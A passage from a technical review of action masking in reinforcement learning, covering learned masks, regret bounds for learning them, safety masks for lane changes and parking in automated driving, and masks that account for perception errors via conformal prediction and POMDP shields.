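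*Learning State-Specific Action Masks for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) compares actions by their rewards as well as by the states they lead to. Its program learns to predict the next state and reward for every action, groups actions with similar predictions and keeps one from each group. It also blocks every action that would leave the state unchanged and earn no reward. In μRTS, agents with this mask reached a return of 35, compared with 30 without a mask and 40 with the exact mask. By the end of training, the learned mask blocked only about 45% of the invalid actions.

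Neither method is suitable for safety. Driving off a cliff has an effect unlike that of any other action, so both masks would allow it. The 2024 method could also block a robot from standing still when nothing around it is moving, although standing still may be the safest choice.

### Logical rules and learned symbols

Sometimes people know the rules, but the agent can't apply them because it sees only an image. In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) have people write the rules in logic, while a network learns to infer the state from the image.

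In one of their tasks, the agent sees a picture of a 5-by-5 Sudoku with handwritten digits and fills in one cell at a time. No number may appear twice in a row or column. The rules refer to 125 statements, such as "the top-left cell contains a 1", but the picture doesn't come with a list of which are true. The program builds the mask in four steps:

1. Before training, it compiles the rules into a circuit that assigns a probability to every combination of true and false statements. Combinations that break a rule, such as two numbers in one cell, always get zero.
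2. A network looks at the picture and sets the circuit's remaining probabilities.
3. The circuit finds the most probable combination, which serves as the program's reading of the board.
4. The program checks each action's precondition against this reading. Writing a 1 in the top-left cell, for example, requires that there be no other 1 in that row or column. If the precondition fails, the mask blocks the action.

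Nobody labels the digits for the network. After each move, it learns only whether the move broke a rule. To use this signal, the program adds up the probabilities of all combinations in which the action's precondition holds:

P(a is allowed | s) = Σ Pr(m | s), over all combinations m that satisfy the precondition of a

Training raises this number if the move was fine and lowers it if the move broke a rule. PPO trains the masked policy at the same time.

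The researchers tested the method on 16 tasks: ordinary and visual Sudoku, placing queens on a chessboard so that none attacks another, and coloring a graph so that neighboring nodes have different colors. The table shows the hardest Sudoku and queens tasks and one of the graph-coloring tasks. PLPG, an earlier method that learns a soft mask, had the fewest violations of the comparison methods on these tasks. The percentages are the share of episodes with at least one forbidden move.

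| Task | PPO reward | PPO violations | PLPG reward | PLPG violations | Learned mask reward | Learned mask violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku 5×5 | −5.2 | 100% | −3.3 | 18.3% | 2.7 | 4.3% |
| 10 queens | −0.6 | 100% | −1.6 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 1.5% |
| Graph 4 | −2.3 | 100% | −2.1 | 11.2% | 1.0 | 0.2% |
| Visual Sudoku 5×5 | −2.2 | 100% | −1.4 | 53.7% | 0.8 | 2.5% |

Plain PPO had to learn the rules by itself, so PLPG is the fairer comparison. The logic also helped the agent learn from very little data. After training on a single forbidden move, a penalty-based agent became less likely to repeat that move, while the agent with the learned mask also avoided three related ones. Replacing the circuit with an ordinary network made performance highly unstable.

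The circuit guarantees a consistent reading, but not necessarily a correct one. If the network mistakes a handwritten 1 for a 4, the board it reads may still obey every rule. The mask would then wrongly allow a second 1 in that row and block a 4. Violations were also more common early in training, before the network had learned to read the digits. The method also needs complete and correct rules, which are available for Sudoku but not for a busy street.

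### How much does it cost to learn a mask?

Reboul and colleagues study this question in a simplified setting. Each action in each state has a known list of d features, φ(s, a), and the mask depends on a hidden list of d weights, u*. An action's score is the dot product φ(s, a)·u*, and the action is valid if its score is positive. Trying an action reveals its exact score, but trying an invalid one ends the episode, so the agent earns no further reward.

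The learner keeps every list of weights that fits the scores seen so far. It certifies an action as valid if every list gives it a positive score, certifies it as invalid if every list gives it a negative score, and otherwise leaves it undecided.

Suppose there are two weights, and the learner knows that they lie within a circle of radius 1. The agent attempts an action with features (1, 0) and sees a score of 0.6. The first weight must be 0.6, so the second lies between −0.8 and 0.8. The learner can now judge actions that the agent has never tried:

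| Features | Possible scores | Status |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | 0.2 to 1.0 | Certified valid |
| (−1, 0.5) | −1.0 to −0.2 | Certified invalid |
| (0.5, 1) | −0.5 to 1.1 | Undecided |

A second score, from any action that involves the second weight, would be enough to determine both weights. In general, d independent scores determine d weights, so a sensible learner makes at most d mistakes, however many states and actions there are.

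The cost of learning is the regret R(T), the reward the agent loses over T episodes compared with the best policy. Each episode has H steps worth up to 1 point each, so a mistake costs at most H. A simple algorithm called version-space optimism assumes in each episode that the most favorable remaining mask is the true one, and follows the best plan for it. If the undecided actions initially span all d feature dimensions, its expected regret is at most

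H · min(T, d)

No algorithm can do much better in the worst case. For any algorithm, there are problems on which its expected regret is at least

(H/4) · min(T, d − 1)

The proof uses a room with d − 1 doors, only one of which opens. Trying a wrong door ends the episode and reveals nothing about the others. With 10 doors and H = 20, the agent tries 4.5 wrong doors on average and loses 90 points, which lies between the two bounds of 50 and 220. (The theorem covers d ≥ 2, but this proof needs at least two doors, so it works only for d ≥ 3.)

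#### When optimism explores at needless cost

Algorithms that look alike in the worst case can differ greatly on other problems. In a second example, some of the wrong doors do open, but they lead to a long hallway that gives 1 point per step. The hallway ends at a copy of the set of doors, with the same scores.

With H = 20, the right door at the start is worth 20 points. The hallway is worth 19 if the agent picks the right door at its end and 18 if it picks a wrong one. Compared with taking the right door at the start, testing an invalid door therefore loses 20 points there but only 2 at the end of the hallway.

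The optimistic agent never uses the hallway, because any untried door at the start might be worth 20 and the hallway is never worth more than 19. If it goes on to test eight invalid doors, it loses 160 points instead of 16.

Reboul and colleagues propose an alternative called λ-planning, which plans a route through certified actions to an undecided action and adds an imaginary bonus, λ, for reaching it. The algorithm uses the smallest bonus that makes this plan look as good as the best result possible under any remaining mask. In the hallway, a bonus of 2 is enough, which equals the reward lost by testing there.

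On 1,000 random problems, however, the two algorithms did about equally well when they started with no information about the mask. λ-planning did better when both started with the mask from a similar task, which gave it certified actions to plan with. The difference in the hallway example is therefore larger than usual.

Exact scores are a strong assumption. A building simulation might report exactly how far a beam is below its load limit, but Zork only accepts or rejects a command. A yes-or-no answer can rule out some weights without determining any of them, so d attempts may no longer be enough. If measurements are noisy, the agent may have to repeat them. The theory also depends on having the right features, because an action certified as valid under a wrong model can still be invalid.

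### Mistakes the agent can't discover

Experience corrects some of a mask's errors better than others. When a mask wrongly allows an action, the agent can try it, and the failure becomes a new training example. But the agent never tries an action that the mask wrongly blocks, so it never sees that action succeed.

Suppose an agent in a dungeon tries "open door" at three locked doors, and its mask learns to block the action at every door. The agent can't open the first unlocked door it reaches. The unmasked Craftax agents recovered from a similar problem because they still tried the action occasionally, but a masked agent never tries the blocked action, so further training doesn't help.

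Evidence about other actions can sometimes correct the mask. In the theory above, one score can change the status of many untried actions. But this works only if the mask generalizes correctly, and faulty generalization caused the mistake at the doors.

Zahavy and colleagues reduce the problem with a margin of error that keeps an action available until the evidence against it is strong, but this leads the agent to attempt more invalid actions. Another solution is to get labels for actions the agent didn't take. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their classifiers with such labels, using a ground-truth mask that labeled every action.

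A simulator can do the same job. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics-Aware Robotic Palletization with Online Masking Inference*, made the pallet task harder by including soft boxes that collapse under heavy ones. Their mask starts out random and learns alongside the agent. The program regularly takes recorded situations and has a simulator test the next box at every position, including those the mask had blocked. (The system then moves the agent's choice to the nearest allowed position, so strictly speaking it uses projection.)

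After training, only 1% of episodes ended with an unstable stack, compared with 95% for a rule-of-thumb mask that ignored weight and stiffness. But 34% ended because the mask allowed no position for the chosen box. The mask may have blocked stable positions for some of those boxes. The training data made such errors harder to correct, because the program saved every situation in which a stack became unstable but only a tenth of the others.

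### Learning about danger

Trial and error works in Zork because a rejected command wastes only one turn. A robot that needed 13 attempts to learn not to swing its arm through an occupied space could injure someone on each attempt. For dangerous actions, the default has to be reversed, so the mask should block each action until there is evidence that it is safe.

The theory suggests how an agent could still learn under this rule. In the example with two weights, the action with features (1, 0.5) is certified valid after the first attempt. If the agent takes that action and sees a score of 0.8, the second weight must be 0.4. The undecided action then has a score of 0.7, so the agent has certified it valid without taking any risk.

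This requires at least one action known from the start to be safe. It also requires a measurement, because a yes-or-no answer about an action already certified as valid adds no information. Where neither is available, the agent can make its mistakes in a simulator, as the pallet robots did, but any errors in the simulator then carry over to the mask.

### What remains of the hard constraint

A learned mask still gives every blocked action zero probability, but a classifier estimates which actions to block. An episode of the 10-queens task takes ten placements, so a violation rate of 1.5% per episode means that roughly one placement in 670 broke the rules despite the mask.

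Raising the classifier's threshold blocks more unsafe actions but also more safe ones, and it can leave the agent with no action at all. If the classifier rates an action as 97% likely to be safe, a 95% threshold allows it and a 99% threshold blocks it. Even the 99% threshold allows a dangerous action that the classifier rates as 99.9% likely to be safe.

The classifier's average accuracy can be misleading too, because the agent doesn't choose actions at random. Suppose a state has 100 dangerous actions, and the classifier has an independent 0.1% chance of wrongly allowing each one. The chance that it allows at least one is about 10%. If a wrongly allowed action earns a high reward, the agent will learn to take it.

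Training also leads the agent into new situations, where the classifier may be less accurate. Wu and colleagues dealt with this by repeatedly training an agent, having the simulator label the situations it reached, and retraining the mask on the larger data set before training a new agent. This reduces errors, but the mask is still not sound, so the induction proof for verified-safe actions doesn't apply. Even an accurate classifier can give wrong results when the sensor data contain errors.

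A designer can still use a learned mask safely by combining it with a verified one and allowing only the actions that both permit. The learned mask removes useless actions, and the verified mask blocks any dangerous ones it misses. But the learned mask must never block the fallback action, such as full braking in a car. Full braking is useless in most traffic situations, so the mask could learn to block it and leave the car with no safe action when it needs to stop.

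## Masks in automated driving

A driving agent can't know what other people on the road will do next. Researchers have mostly applied masks to two tasks that make this uncertainty easier to handle: choosing a lane on a highway, where there are few possible actions, and parking, where most obstacles don't move.

### One lane change from start to finish

Krasowski, Wang and Althoff (2020) built a lane-change mask from set-based prediction, which computes every place another vehicle could reach instead of guessing where it will go.

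An automated car is traveling at 30 meters per second in the middle lane of a three-lane highway. The agent can move to the left lane, move to the right lane or stay in its lane. Each maneuver takes three seconds, during which the car keeps a constant speed and covers 90 meters. The program assumes that other vehicles may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² or brake at up to 8 m/s². The automated car can also brake at 8 m/s², so it needs 56 meters to stop after the maneuver.

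The table measures positions from where the car's front bumper is now.

| Maneuver | Vehicle in that lane | Where it could be after 3 seconds | Space the automated car needs | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change left | Car 25 m behind, at 35 m/s | Front between 44 and 89 m | 85 to 90 m for the car itself | Blocks |
| Change right | Truck 120 m ahead, at 25 m/s | Rear at 159 m or beyond | Up to 146 m, including room to stop | Allows |
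| Hold speed | Car 110 m ahead, at 30 m/s | Rear at 164 m or beyond | Up to 146 m, including room to stop | Allows |

Suppose the policy gave these maneuvers probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. The mask removes the first, and the other two rise to 0.2 and 0.8. (A real program would test many moments during the maneuver, not only the end.)

Suppose the truck and the car ahead are each only 60 meters away. Their rear ends could be at 99 and 114 meters, both less than the 146 meters the automated car needs, so the mask blocks all three maneuvers. The program then falls back on adaptive cruise control, which stays in the lane and adjusts the speed to keep a safe distance. This is safer than holding speed because cruise control can brake as soon as the car ahead does.

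Krasowski, Wang and Althoff tested their mask on highD, a set of drone recordings of German highway traffic. *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) reports that the masked agent had no collisions and learned much faster than one that explored without a mask. The test took vehicle positions from the recordings rather than from a car's own sensors, and it did not use a physical car.

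### Other masks for traffic

A simpler check uses only the distance between two vehicles. Mirchevska and colleagues (2018) combined a learned lane-change policy with a formal check of safe distances on simulated highways, so the agent could select only actions that passed. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, define the safe distance as the gap at which a following vehicle can still avoid a collision if the one ahead brakes as hard as possible. If both vehicles brake equally hard, this is approximately

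d = v_f · t + (v_f² − v_l²) / (2b)

where v_f and v_l are the speeds of the following and leading vehicles, t is the reaction time and b is the deceleration. A car at 30 m/s behind a truck at 25 m/s needs 32 meters if it reacts in half a second and both can brake at 8 m/s².

In Yan and colleagues' system, safe distances determine which of up to 11 Q-networks may act, restricting the available maneuvers. They tested it in the driving simulator CARLA, which supplied the true positions of all vehicles. Where no vehicle is in range, the program assumes one at the edge of the range, driving at the speed limit if it is ahead and standing still if it is behind. These are the most harmless assumptions possible, so a real car that failed to detect a vehicle could allow a dangerous lane change.

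*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (Pathare, Laine and Chehreghani, 2026) masks the actions of an agent driving a simulated truck with a semitrailer. The mask blocks lane changes that would take the truck off the road or into a gap that is too small. The agent's other six actions set the truck's speed or its time gap to the vehicle ahead, and ordinary control software carries them out.

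*DRNet* (2023) masks the Q-values of an agent on simulated highways. If the car is in the leftmost lane and closing in on another vehicle, the mask blocks accelerating and changing lanes to the left. The paper describes the mask as a multiplication by 0 or 1. A programmer shouldn't multiply the Q-values themselves this way, because a blocked action would get a value of 0 and rank above allowed actions with negative values, such as −3 and −1.

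Rudolf, Gao and colleagues (2022) enforced traffic rules with a mask written in fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the car behind is approaching fast" can be partly true. Delavari and colleagues report that the mask blocked overtaking on the right and cutting off faster traffic, and sped up learning on simulated highway merges. The mask covered only lane changes, so it couldn't prevent the agent from driving into the vehicle ahead.

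*Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura, 2019) trained an agent to cross intersections while blocking actions that conflicted with a probabilistic forecast of other vehicles' positions. The agent learned to cross without collisions in simulation. The forecasts came from a perception module, and the safety guarantee is only as reliable as the forecast probabilities.

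### A steering mask that slowed learning

Delavari and colleagues' own experiment, also in CARLA, used a mask to block abrupt steering rather than collisions. The agent chose from 11 steering positions and two throttle settings, 22 combinations in all. The mask allowed only steering positions within two steps of the current one, which left at most 10 combinations. It needed only the car's last steering command.

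They compared this mask with no mask and with a relative method, in which the agent chooses how much to change the steering. All three agents trained with PPO for 4 million steps. The table gives their success rates on 11 test routes, with five attempts at each.

| Routes | No mask | Mask | Relative steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 straight | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 with one turn | 75% | 25% | 70% |
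| 2 with several turns | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Full training route | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| All 11 routes | 64% | 64% | 78% |

The masked and unmasked agents completed the same share of attempts overall. The masked agent generally stayed closer to the center of its lane but learned more slowly. It took 2.75 million steps to reach the target reward, compared with 1.88 million without a mask and 1.02 million with relative steering.

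One possible reason is that "steer slightly further left" means the same thing in every state, so the relative agent can apply what it learns in one bend to the next. The masked agent has to learn about each steering position separately. The agents acted without randomness in the tests, so repeated attempts at a route probably ended alike, which would make the effective sample size closer to the 11 routes than to the 55 attempts.

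### Parking with a mask

Masks suit parking well because the car moves slowly and the program can test each short movement against nearby obstacles. *HOPE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2024) computes the largest safe step for each steering angle. The program measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in 120 directions and compares these distances with the area the car would sweep through. It calculates the swept areas once, before training, so computing each mask takes only 2.8 milliseconds.

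The mask affects the choice of action in two ways. First, it multiplies each action's probability by the fraction of a full step that the car can safely take. If that fraction is 20% for steering left and 80% for going straight, and the network gives both the same probability, going straight becomes four times as likely as steering left. Unlike a mask of zeros and ones, this one makes the car more likely to choose directions with more room. Second, the program cuts the chosen speed to the safe limit, which is a form of projection.

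The researchers trained agents with PPO and SAC for 100,000 episodes and ran 2,000 tests per type of parking space. Within 10 meters of the target, the planner could switch to a standard geometric path if one was free of obstacles. For comparison, they trained versions in which the network still received the mask as input but the mask did not constrain the actions.

| Parking task | PPO, mask | PPO, no mask | SAC, mask | SAC, no mask |
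|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular, normal | 100% | 96.9% | 100% | 96.5% |
| Parallel, normal | 99.4% | 94.7% | 99.7% | 49.1% |
| Parallel, complex | 97.5% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 36.5% |
| Parallel, extreme | 94.2% | 62.4% | 97.5% | 23.4% |

The mask mattered most in the tightest spaces, which could be as little as 0.6 meters longer than the car. Most possible movements there end in a collision, so an unmasked agent has few successes to learn from, as in μRTS.

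#### Tests on physical cars

Jiang and colleagues also installed the planner in a car with several LiDAR sensors, which measure distances with laser light. In an indoor garage, the car completed a perpendicular, a parallel and a dead-end parking task. The paper doesn't give the number of attempts. To guard against perception errors, the researchers added virtual obstacles to neighboring parking spaces on the network's map. A separate module made the car yield to moving obstacles, which the mask didn't cover.

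In *RL-OGM-Parking*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use a mask that also limits the speed at each steering angle and locates obstacles with a grid map that the program builds from LiDAR data. They tested a physical car 20 times in each of three situations in an underground garage. It succeeded in 100% of attempts at perpendicular parking, 85% at parallel parking and 60% in a narrow dead end. These rates don't separate collisions from attempts in which the car failed to reach the space, so they don't show how well the mask prevented collisions.

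#### Harder tests of the same approach

A car can avoid every obstacle and still fail to park. In *A Diffusion-Refined Planner with Reinforcement Learning Priors for Space-Constrained Parking*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained planners with the HOPE method and tested them on simulated scenes with a limit of 50 steps instead of 200. In the hardest scenes, the PPO planner succeeded in 28.8% of attempts and the SAC planner in 43.2%. The planners' listed inputs don't include a mask, so the lower success rates don't show that masking failed.

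*NeuralParker* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared HOPE, which uses an action mask, with a new planner that doesn't. In simulation, the new planner solved 97.4% of the test episodes. About 71% of the episodes were solved by both planners, so HOPE can't have solved more than about 74%.

This comparison is weak evidence about masking, because HOPE had three other disadvantages. It detected obstacles only within 10 meters, while the new planner had a map of the whole area. It trained for a tenth as many episodes as in the original study. Its mask protected the car's whole body, while the test counted a collision only if a single reference point touched an obstacle. The mask therefore blocked movements that the test would have accepted.

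The choice of collision test greatly affects the success rate. A simpler version of the new planner, also tested on 47 difficult situations that delivery vehicles had recorded with their own sensors, succeeded in 93% when only the reference point had to stay clear, but in 60% when the whole vehicle did. The paper calls this a real-vehicle experiment, but the planned paths were driven only in simulation.

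### How far the evidence reaches

In simulated urban driving, *From Imitation to Exploration* (2024) uses a mask to trim planned paths so that they avoid the stationary obstacles in the current sensor data. The agent has to learn how to deal with anything that moves, including pedestrians and traffic from every direction.

| Study | What the mask blocks | What the mask reads | Physical car |
|---|---|---|---|
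| Mirchevska and colleagues | Actions without a safe distance | Simulator | No |
| Krasowski, Wang and Althoff | Lane changes that could conflict with other vehicles | Drone recordings | No |
| Rudolf and colleagues | Lane changes that break traffic rules | Simulator | No |
| Isele and colleagues | Actions that conflict with forecasts | Perception module in simulation | No |
| *DRNet* | Risky lane changes and acceleration | Simulator | No |
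| Yan and colleagues | Maneuvers without a safe distance | Simulator | No |
| Pathare and colleagues | Lane changes off the road or into small gaps | Simulator | No |
| Delavari and colleagues | Abrupt steering | Last steering command | No |
| *From Imitation to Exploration* | Paths into stationary obstacles | Simulated sensor data | No |
| *HOPE* | Steps into nearby obstacles | Simulated LiDAR, then real LiDAR | Yes |
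| *RL-OGM-Parking* | Steps into nearby obstacles | LiDAR grid map | Yes |
| *NeuralParker* (test of HOPE) | Steps into nearby obstacles | Simulated distances | No |

In these studies, the only masks that ran on physical cars were for parking, and they covered only stationary obstacles. HOPE limits the speed to 2.5 m/s, from which a car braking at 5 m/s² stops in about 0.6 meters. The same car needs 90 meters to stop from 30 m/s. A parking mask can therefore work with accurate measurements of the car's immediate surroundings, while a highway mask requires predictions of what distant vehicles will do.

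The highway studies tested that harder problem, but mostly with exact positions. If a sensor's reading of another vehicle's speed is off by 2 m/s, the predicted position is off by 6 meters after three seconds, which could change whether the mask allows a lane change. The results support using masks to speed up learning and to avoid collisions in simulation, but they don't show how often a car using a mask would crash in real traffic.

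### Can caution leave the car stuck?

If a mask is based on worst-case assumptions about every other driver, it may never allow the car to enter a gap. In the lane-change example, the car can move into the right lane only if the truck is at least 107 meters ahead. In heavy traffic, another vehicle will usually be in that space. The car can safely stay in its lane on an open highway, but on an entrance ramp it has to merge before the ramp ends.

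Collision counts don't reveal whether a mask is too restrictive, since a car that never changes lanes may also avoid collisions. Krasowski and colleagues therefore require the set of verified-safe actions to be "sufficiently large" as well as safe.

The mask can be made less restrictive, without assuming that other drivers will behave well, if the car commits to less at a time. The 107 meters come from setting t = 3 in the safe-distance formula, which assumes the car can't react for three seconds. If the program checks again during the lane change and can brake or turn back within half a second, 32 meters is enough. Predictions are also much more precise over short periods. With the limits in the example, the range of positions another vehicle could reach is 5 meters long after one second and 45 meters after three. However, the car must be able to abandon the maneuver safely at every stage.

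Another answer is to rule out unlikely behavior by other drivers. Isele and colleagues suggest assuming that other vehicles hold their speed or take their most probable action, and acknowledge that this ignores hostile behavior. Legal safety similarly excludes some mistakes by other drivers. Assuming that the truck will brake at no more than 3 m/s² reduces the required gap from 107 to about 48 meters. But if the truck then brakes at 8 m/s², the car hits it before the maneuver ends.

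Better traffic models could show which assumptions are reasonable, but *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2025) notes that accurate models are hard to obtain when road users respond to one another. Checking more often is therefore the better first step, because it reduces caution without weakening the guarantee.

### Situations the designer didn't foresee

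Hand-written masks have a different weakness. Yan and colleagues warn that hand-written driving rules often become brittle in complex traffic, and a mask turns such a rule into an absolute ban. A ban on overtaking on the right could trap a car behind a broken-down vehicle in the left lane. Delavari and colleagues' steering mask makes driving smoother, but it would prevent a sudden swerve around a child, because the car needs three decisions to go from straight ahead to its sharpest turn.

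Set-based prediction reduces this problem because it doesn't need a separate rule for every situation. The same calculation covers a driver who brakes for an animal and one who brakes for no reason. The method still depends on assumptions people choose, such as how hard vehicles can brake and which way they travel, so a car driving the wrong way could be outside every predicted region.

Designers can also keep the mask small. The mask in *From Imitation to Exploration* covers only stationary obstacles and leaves the rest to learning. This avoids wrongly blocking many actions, but the mask does not prevent collisions with pedestrians or other cars. A rule with legitimate exceptions, such as the ban on overtaking on the right, usually works better as a penalty.

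## Masks computed from what the agent perceives

The highway studies mostly gave the mask exact positions, but a car on a real road must estimate them from sensor data. A deployed agent therefore uses the mask m(ŝ, a) rather than m(s, a), where ŝ is the perceived state. Blocked actions still have zero probability, but they are the actions that would be dangerous if the estimate were right.

The proofs for safety masks mostly don't address this problem. Krasowski and colleagues assume that the state is "fully observable with bounded precision" and don't discuss partially observable environments further. In Pranger and Könighofer's toolkit, the user writes a function that translates each observation into a state of the safety model, and the program looks up the mask for that state. If the observation or the translation is wrong, the agent gets the mask for the wrong state.

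### A misread distance

In the braking example, the car travels at 20 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so holding speed for another second requires a gap of 60 meters. Suppose the obstacle is 50 meters away but the sensor reads 65. The mask wrongly allows the agent to hold its speed, and one second later the gap is 30 meters. Even if the car then brakes fully, it hits the obstacle at

√(20² − 2 × 5 × 30) = 10 m/s

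With a correct reading, the mask would have allowed only braking, and the car would have stopped with 10 meters to spare.

If the engineers know the sensor is never wrong by more than 15 meters, the mask can assume the shortest gap that fits the reading.

| Reading | Possible true gap | Allowed without a margin | Allowed with a 15 m margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 m | 65 to 95 m | Brake, hold, accelerate | Brake, hold |
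| 65 m | 50 to 80 m | Brake, hold | Brake |
| 50 m | 35 to 65 m | Brake | None |

The margin prevents the crash, but it also blocks safe actions. If the reading of 65 meters is correct, holding speed would be safe, but the mask blocks it. At a reading of 50 meters, the mask is empty because the true gap might be too short even for braking, so the car has to use its fallback action.

### Checking every possible state

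The margin is a special case of a general rule. Let B be the set of states consistent with what the agent has observed. The mask allows an action only if it is safe in all of them:

A(B) = {a : φ(s, a) = 1 for every s in B}

If B contains the true state, every allowed action is safe in that state. This guarantee can fail when the sensor error exceeds the bound used to compute B. If the sensor reads 75 meters when the true gap is 55, the error is 20 meters, which exceeds the assumed bound of 15. The mask then allows the car to hold its speed, and the car crashes at about 7 m/s.

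Earlier observations can make B smaller. Suppose the sensor reads 80 meters and the car holds its speed for a second. The true gap was at least 65 meters, so it is now at least 45. If the next reading is 30 meters, that reading alone would allow a gap as short as 15 meters, and the mask would be empty. Together, the two readings allow only a gap of exactly 45 meters, so braking is still verified as safe.

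The mask can also be empty because different possible states require different actions. A robot at a fork may know that one side has a hole but not which side. The safe direction differs between the two possible states, so the mask allows neither direction. The program therefore has to look ahead and keep the robot away from such forks unless it can find out where the hole is.

Carr and colleagues' shield computes its mask from what the agent has perceived. After each action and observation, the shield updates the set of states the agent could be in. It allows an action only if every set that might result still leaves a way to avoid danger and reach the goal. In one task, the agent has to get past another robot that it can see only at close range. At one point the shield blocked moving south or east, and the agent scanned the grid, which revealed where the other robot was.

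The shielded agents never broke the safety rule during training either, while agents without the shield broke it an average of 3,153 times in 5,000 episodes. Giving agents the set of possible states without restricting their actions did not make them safe.

The program needs a model of which events are possible, but not of how likely each one is. If the model leaves out a possible event, the program may discard the true state and then allow a dangerous action.

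### Error margins for continuous control

Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, apply a similar margin to continuous actions. A control barrier function h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. In the braking example, it could be the spare distance. The controller may let h fall quickly when it is large but must stop it from falling at the edge. With an estimated state x̂ and control input u, the condition becomes

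ḣ(x̂, u) − ε · (c₁ + c₂‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂))

Here ḣ is the predicted rate of change of h, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, and ε is the largest possible error in the estimate. The constants c₁ and c₂ reflect how sensitive the condition is to small changes in the state. The margin grows with the size of the input because a strong input chosen for the wrong state can do more harm. Dean and colleagues use projection to find the nearest allowed input, but a continuous mask could use the same condition.

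In a simulation, a Segway's measured pitch angle was consistently 0.2 too low. An ordinary barrier function let the Segway leave the safe region, while the robust version kept it inside. The result was the same when a model trained on 800 labeled camera images estimated the Segway's position and pitch. In the robust run, the Segway stayed safe even though the largest error, 0.201, slightly exceeded the assumed limit of 0.2.

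This method needs an error limit that holds in every safe state, whereas machine learning research usually focuses on average error. If the limit is too large, there may be no input that meets the condition. Dean and colleagues note that controllers often relax the condition in practice, which gives up the strict guarantee.

### Estimating the error from data

Conformal prediction replaces a known error limit with one estimated from data. Engineers run the perception network on labeled images it wasn't trained on. They choose a cutoff so that the states scoring above it include the true state in, say, 95% of cases. For each new image, the network then outputs a set of possible states instead of a single estimate.

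In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) built a shield that allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the agent's set of possible current states. They tested it with images from a simulated wheeled robot, which stood in for an airplane following the centerline of a taxiway. A network sorted each image into one of 15 combinations of position and heading. Raising the confidence level reduced the chance of leaving the taxiway, but it also made the sets larger and more often left the agent with no allowed action. At 95% confidence, the agent was more likely to complete its run than with a shield that trusted a single estimate. At 99% and above, it was less likely to complete its run because it often got stuck.

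The 95% figure applies only if the images the agent sees resemble those used to set the cutoff. The researchers placed the robot at random to collect their images, while a working agent sees the places its policy and mask lead it to. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded agent and repeating the process, but leave open whether this would establish the guarantee. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) addresses the same problem for learned models of how a system moves. Its method limits how much the model's error can grow with each policy update, which preserves the guarantee as the policy changes.

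An average can also hide poor performance in particular situations. Suppose nine out of ten objects are in the middle of the camera's view. If the set includes the true state 99% of the time there and 59% of the time near the edges, the overall figure is still 95%. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) reports that errors increase sharply near the edges of the view. Its method therefore computes separate error limits for different regions, which keeps the margins small where the camera is accurate.

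### Using probabilities

A mask that considers every possible state gives a remote possibility as much weight as a likely one. Two other methods use the probabilities.

The first makes dangerous actions less likely without blocking them. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, multiply the policy's probability for each action by the estimated probability that the action is safe, then rescale:

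π⁺(a|s) = π(a|s) · P(safe|s, a) / Σ_b π(b|s) · P(safe|s, b)

In one example, there is an 80% chance of an obstacle ahead, and accelerating toward an obstacle causes a crash 90% of the time. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. If the policy initially gives accelerating and braking equal probability, and braking is certain to be safe, the probability of accelerating falls from 0.5 to 0.22. The constraint is soft because the agent still accelerates about one time in five.

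Yang and colleagues compared PLPG, the soft method from the Sudoku comparison, with a hard shield that had to round each sensor reading to 0 or 1, so it treated a 40% chance of fire as no fire. In three games, PLPG had 24.5% fewer violations than the hard shield when the sensors were more than 99% accurate, and 25.7% fewer when they were perfect. Yang and colleagues see the first result as evidence that rounding is harmful, but better handling of noise can't explain most of the difference, because it was about as large with perfect sensors. In the car-racing game, the safety sensors didn't capture the car's speed, and even with perfect readings the hard shield led to 18% more violations than having no shield.

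The second method keeps the hard constraint. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) uses labeled data to estimate how often the perception system gives each reading in each true state, with a confidence interval for every rate. These rates stay the same when the policy changes, even though the agent then visits different states. The program then tracks every probability distribution over states that fits the intervals and the agent's history. It allows an action only if the action is safe with probability at least β under every one of these distributions.

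Suppose an action is safe only in state 1, and the probability of being in state 1 is between 0.4 and 0.6. The agent gets a reading that occurs 70% to 90% of the time in state 1 and 20% to 40% of the time in state 2. In the least favorable case, the probability of being in state 1 becomes

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

In the best case, it becomes 0.87. The mask uses the lower figure, so it allows the action if β is 0.5 and blocks it if β is 0.6.

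If the intervals contain the true rates, the probability of staying safe for H steps is at least (βγ)^H, where γ is the minimum chance that an action from the original shield keeps the system in the safe region. Even with β = 0.95 and γ = 1, this guarantees only a 36% chance of staying safe for 20 steps.

Scarbro and Mangal tested several shields on simulated agents, replacing each blocked action with a random allowed one. The table shows two of their tasks. The taxiing task is similar to the earlier one, and the obstacle task has 50 states but only three different observations. "Stuck" means the shield blocked every action.

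| Shield | Taxiing: failed | Taxiing: stuck | Obstacles: failed | Obstacles: stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading only | 8.5% | 91.5% | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| Carr and colleagues | Few | Almost all | 1–2% | 98–99% |
| One probability estimate, with history | 35.5% | 15.5% | 16% | 52% |
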